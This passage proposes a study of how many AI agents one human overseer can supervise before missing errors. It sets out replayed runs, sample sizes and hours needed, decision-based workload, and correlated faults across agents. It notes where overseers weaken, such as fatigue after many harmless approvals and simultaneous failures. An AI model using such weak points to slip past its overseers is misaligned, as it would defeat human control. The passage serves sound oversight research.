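To measure how the number of agents affects the share of errors caught, researchers could have experts with plenty of time identify the errors in recorded runs, then replay the runs at normal speed as if the agents were working live. They would randomly assign overseers to 2, 5, 10 or 20 agents with the same mix of tasks, and let them stop any run. For each error, the researchers would record whether the overseer opened the run, recognised the problem and stopped the agent before the harm was done. They would also count false alarms, because an overseer who stopped every run would catch every error. A replay can't respond to new instructions, so testing how well overseers redirect an agent would require live runs.

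Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40% between two of the groups, researchers would need about 356 errors in each group if every error were an independent test. But one person's results are correlated, because some people are better reviewers than others. If each overseer faced 20 errors and that correlation were 0.1, each group would need about 1,030 errors and 52 overseers, for a total of 208 overseers across the four groups.

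If 2% of runs contained an error, each overseer would have to oversee 1,000 runs to face 20 errors. At six minutes a run, that is about 100 hours per person and 20,800 hours in total, or 13 years of work for one person at Indiana's 1,566 hours a year. Putting errors in 10% of runs would cut the total to about 4,200 hours, but people would probably miss a smaller share of the errors than in real work. The researchers could run most of the study at 10% and a smaller part at 2% to estimate the difference. They would also have to spread each person's hours over several weeks, because a single session can't measure how people review after approving hundreds of harmless actions.

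A second comparison could test whether decisions are a better unit of workload than agents. Each person in one group would oversee five agents that each need 20 decisions a day, and each person in the other would oversee 20 agents that each need five. Everyone would face 100 decisions a day of the same difficulty. If both groups missed about the same share of errors, the number of agents would matter little in itself. If the group with 20 agents each missed more, switching between agents would itself add to the workload, and the formula for review time would need some extra minutes for each agent.

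In some sessions, the researchers could introduce the same fault into several agents at once. An overseer who doesn't recognise the common cause might stop the faulty agents one by one while the rest carry on, instead of stopping them all together. An overseer may be able to handle far fewer agents when many fail at once than on an ordinary day.
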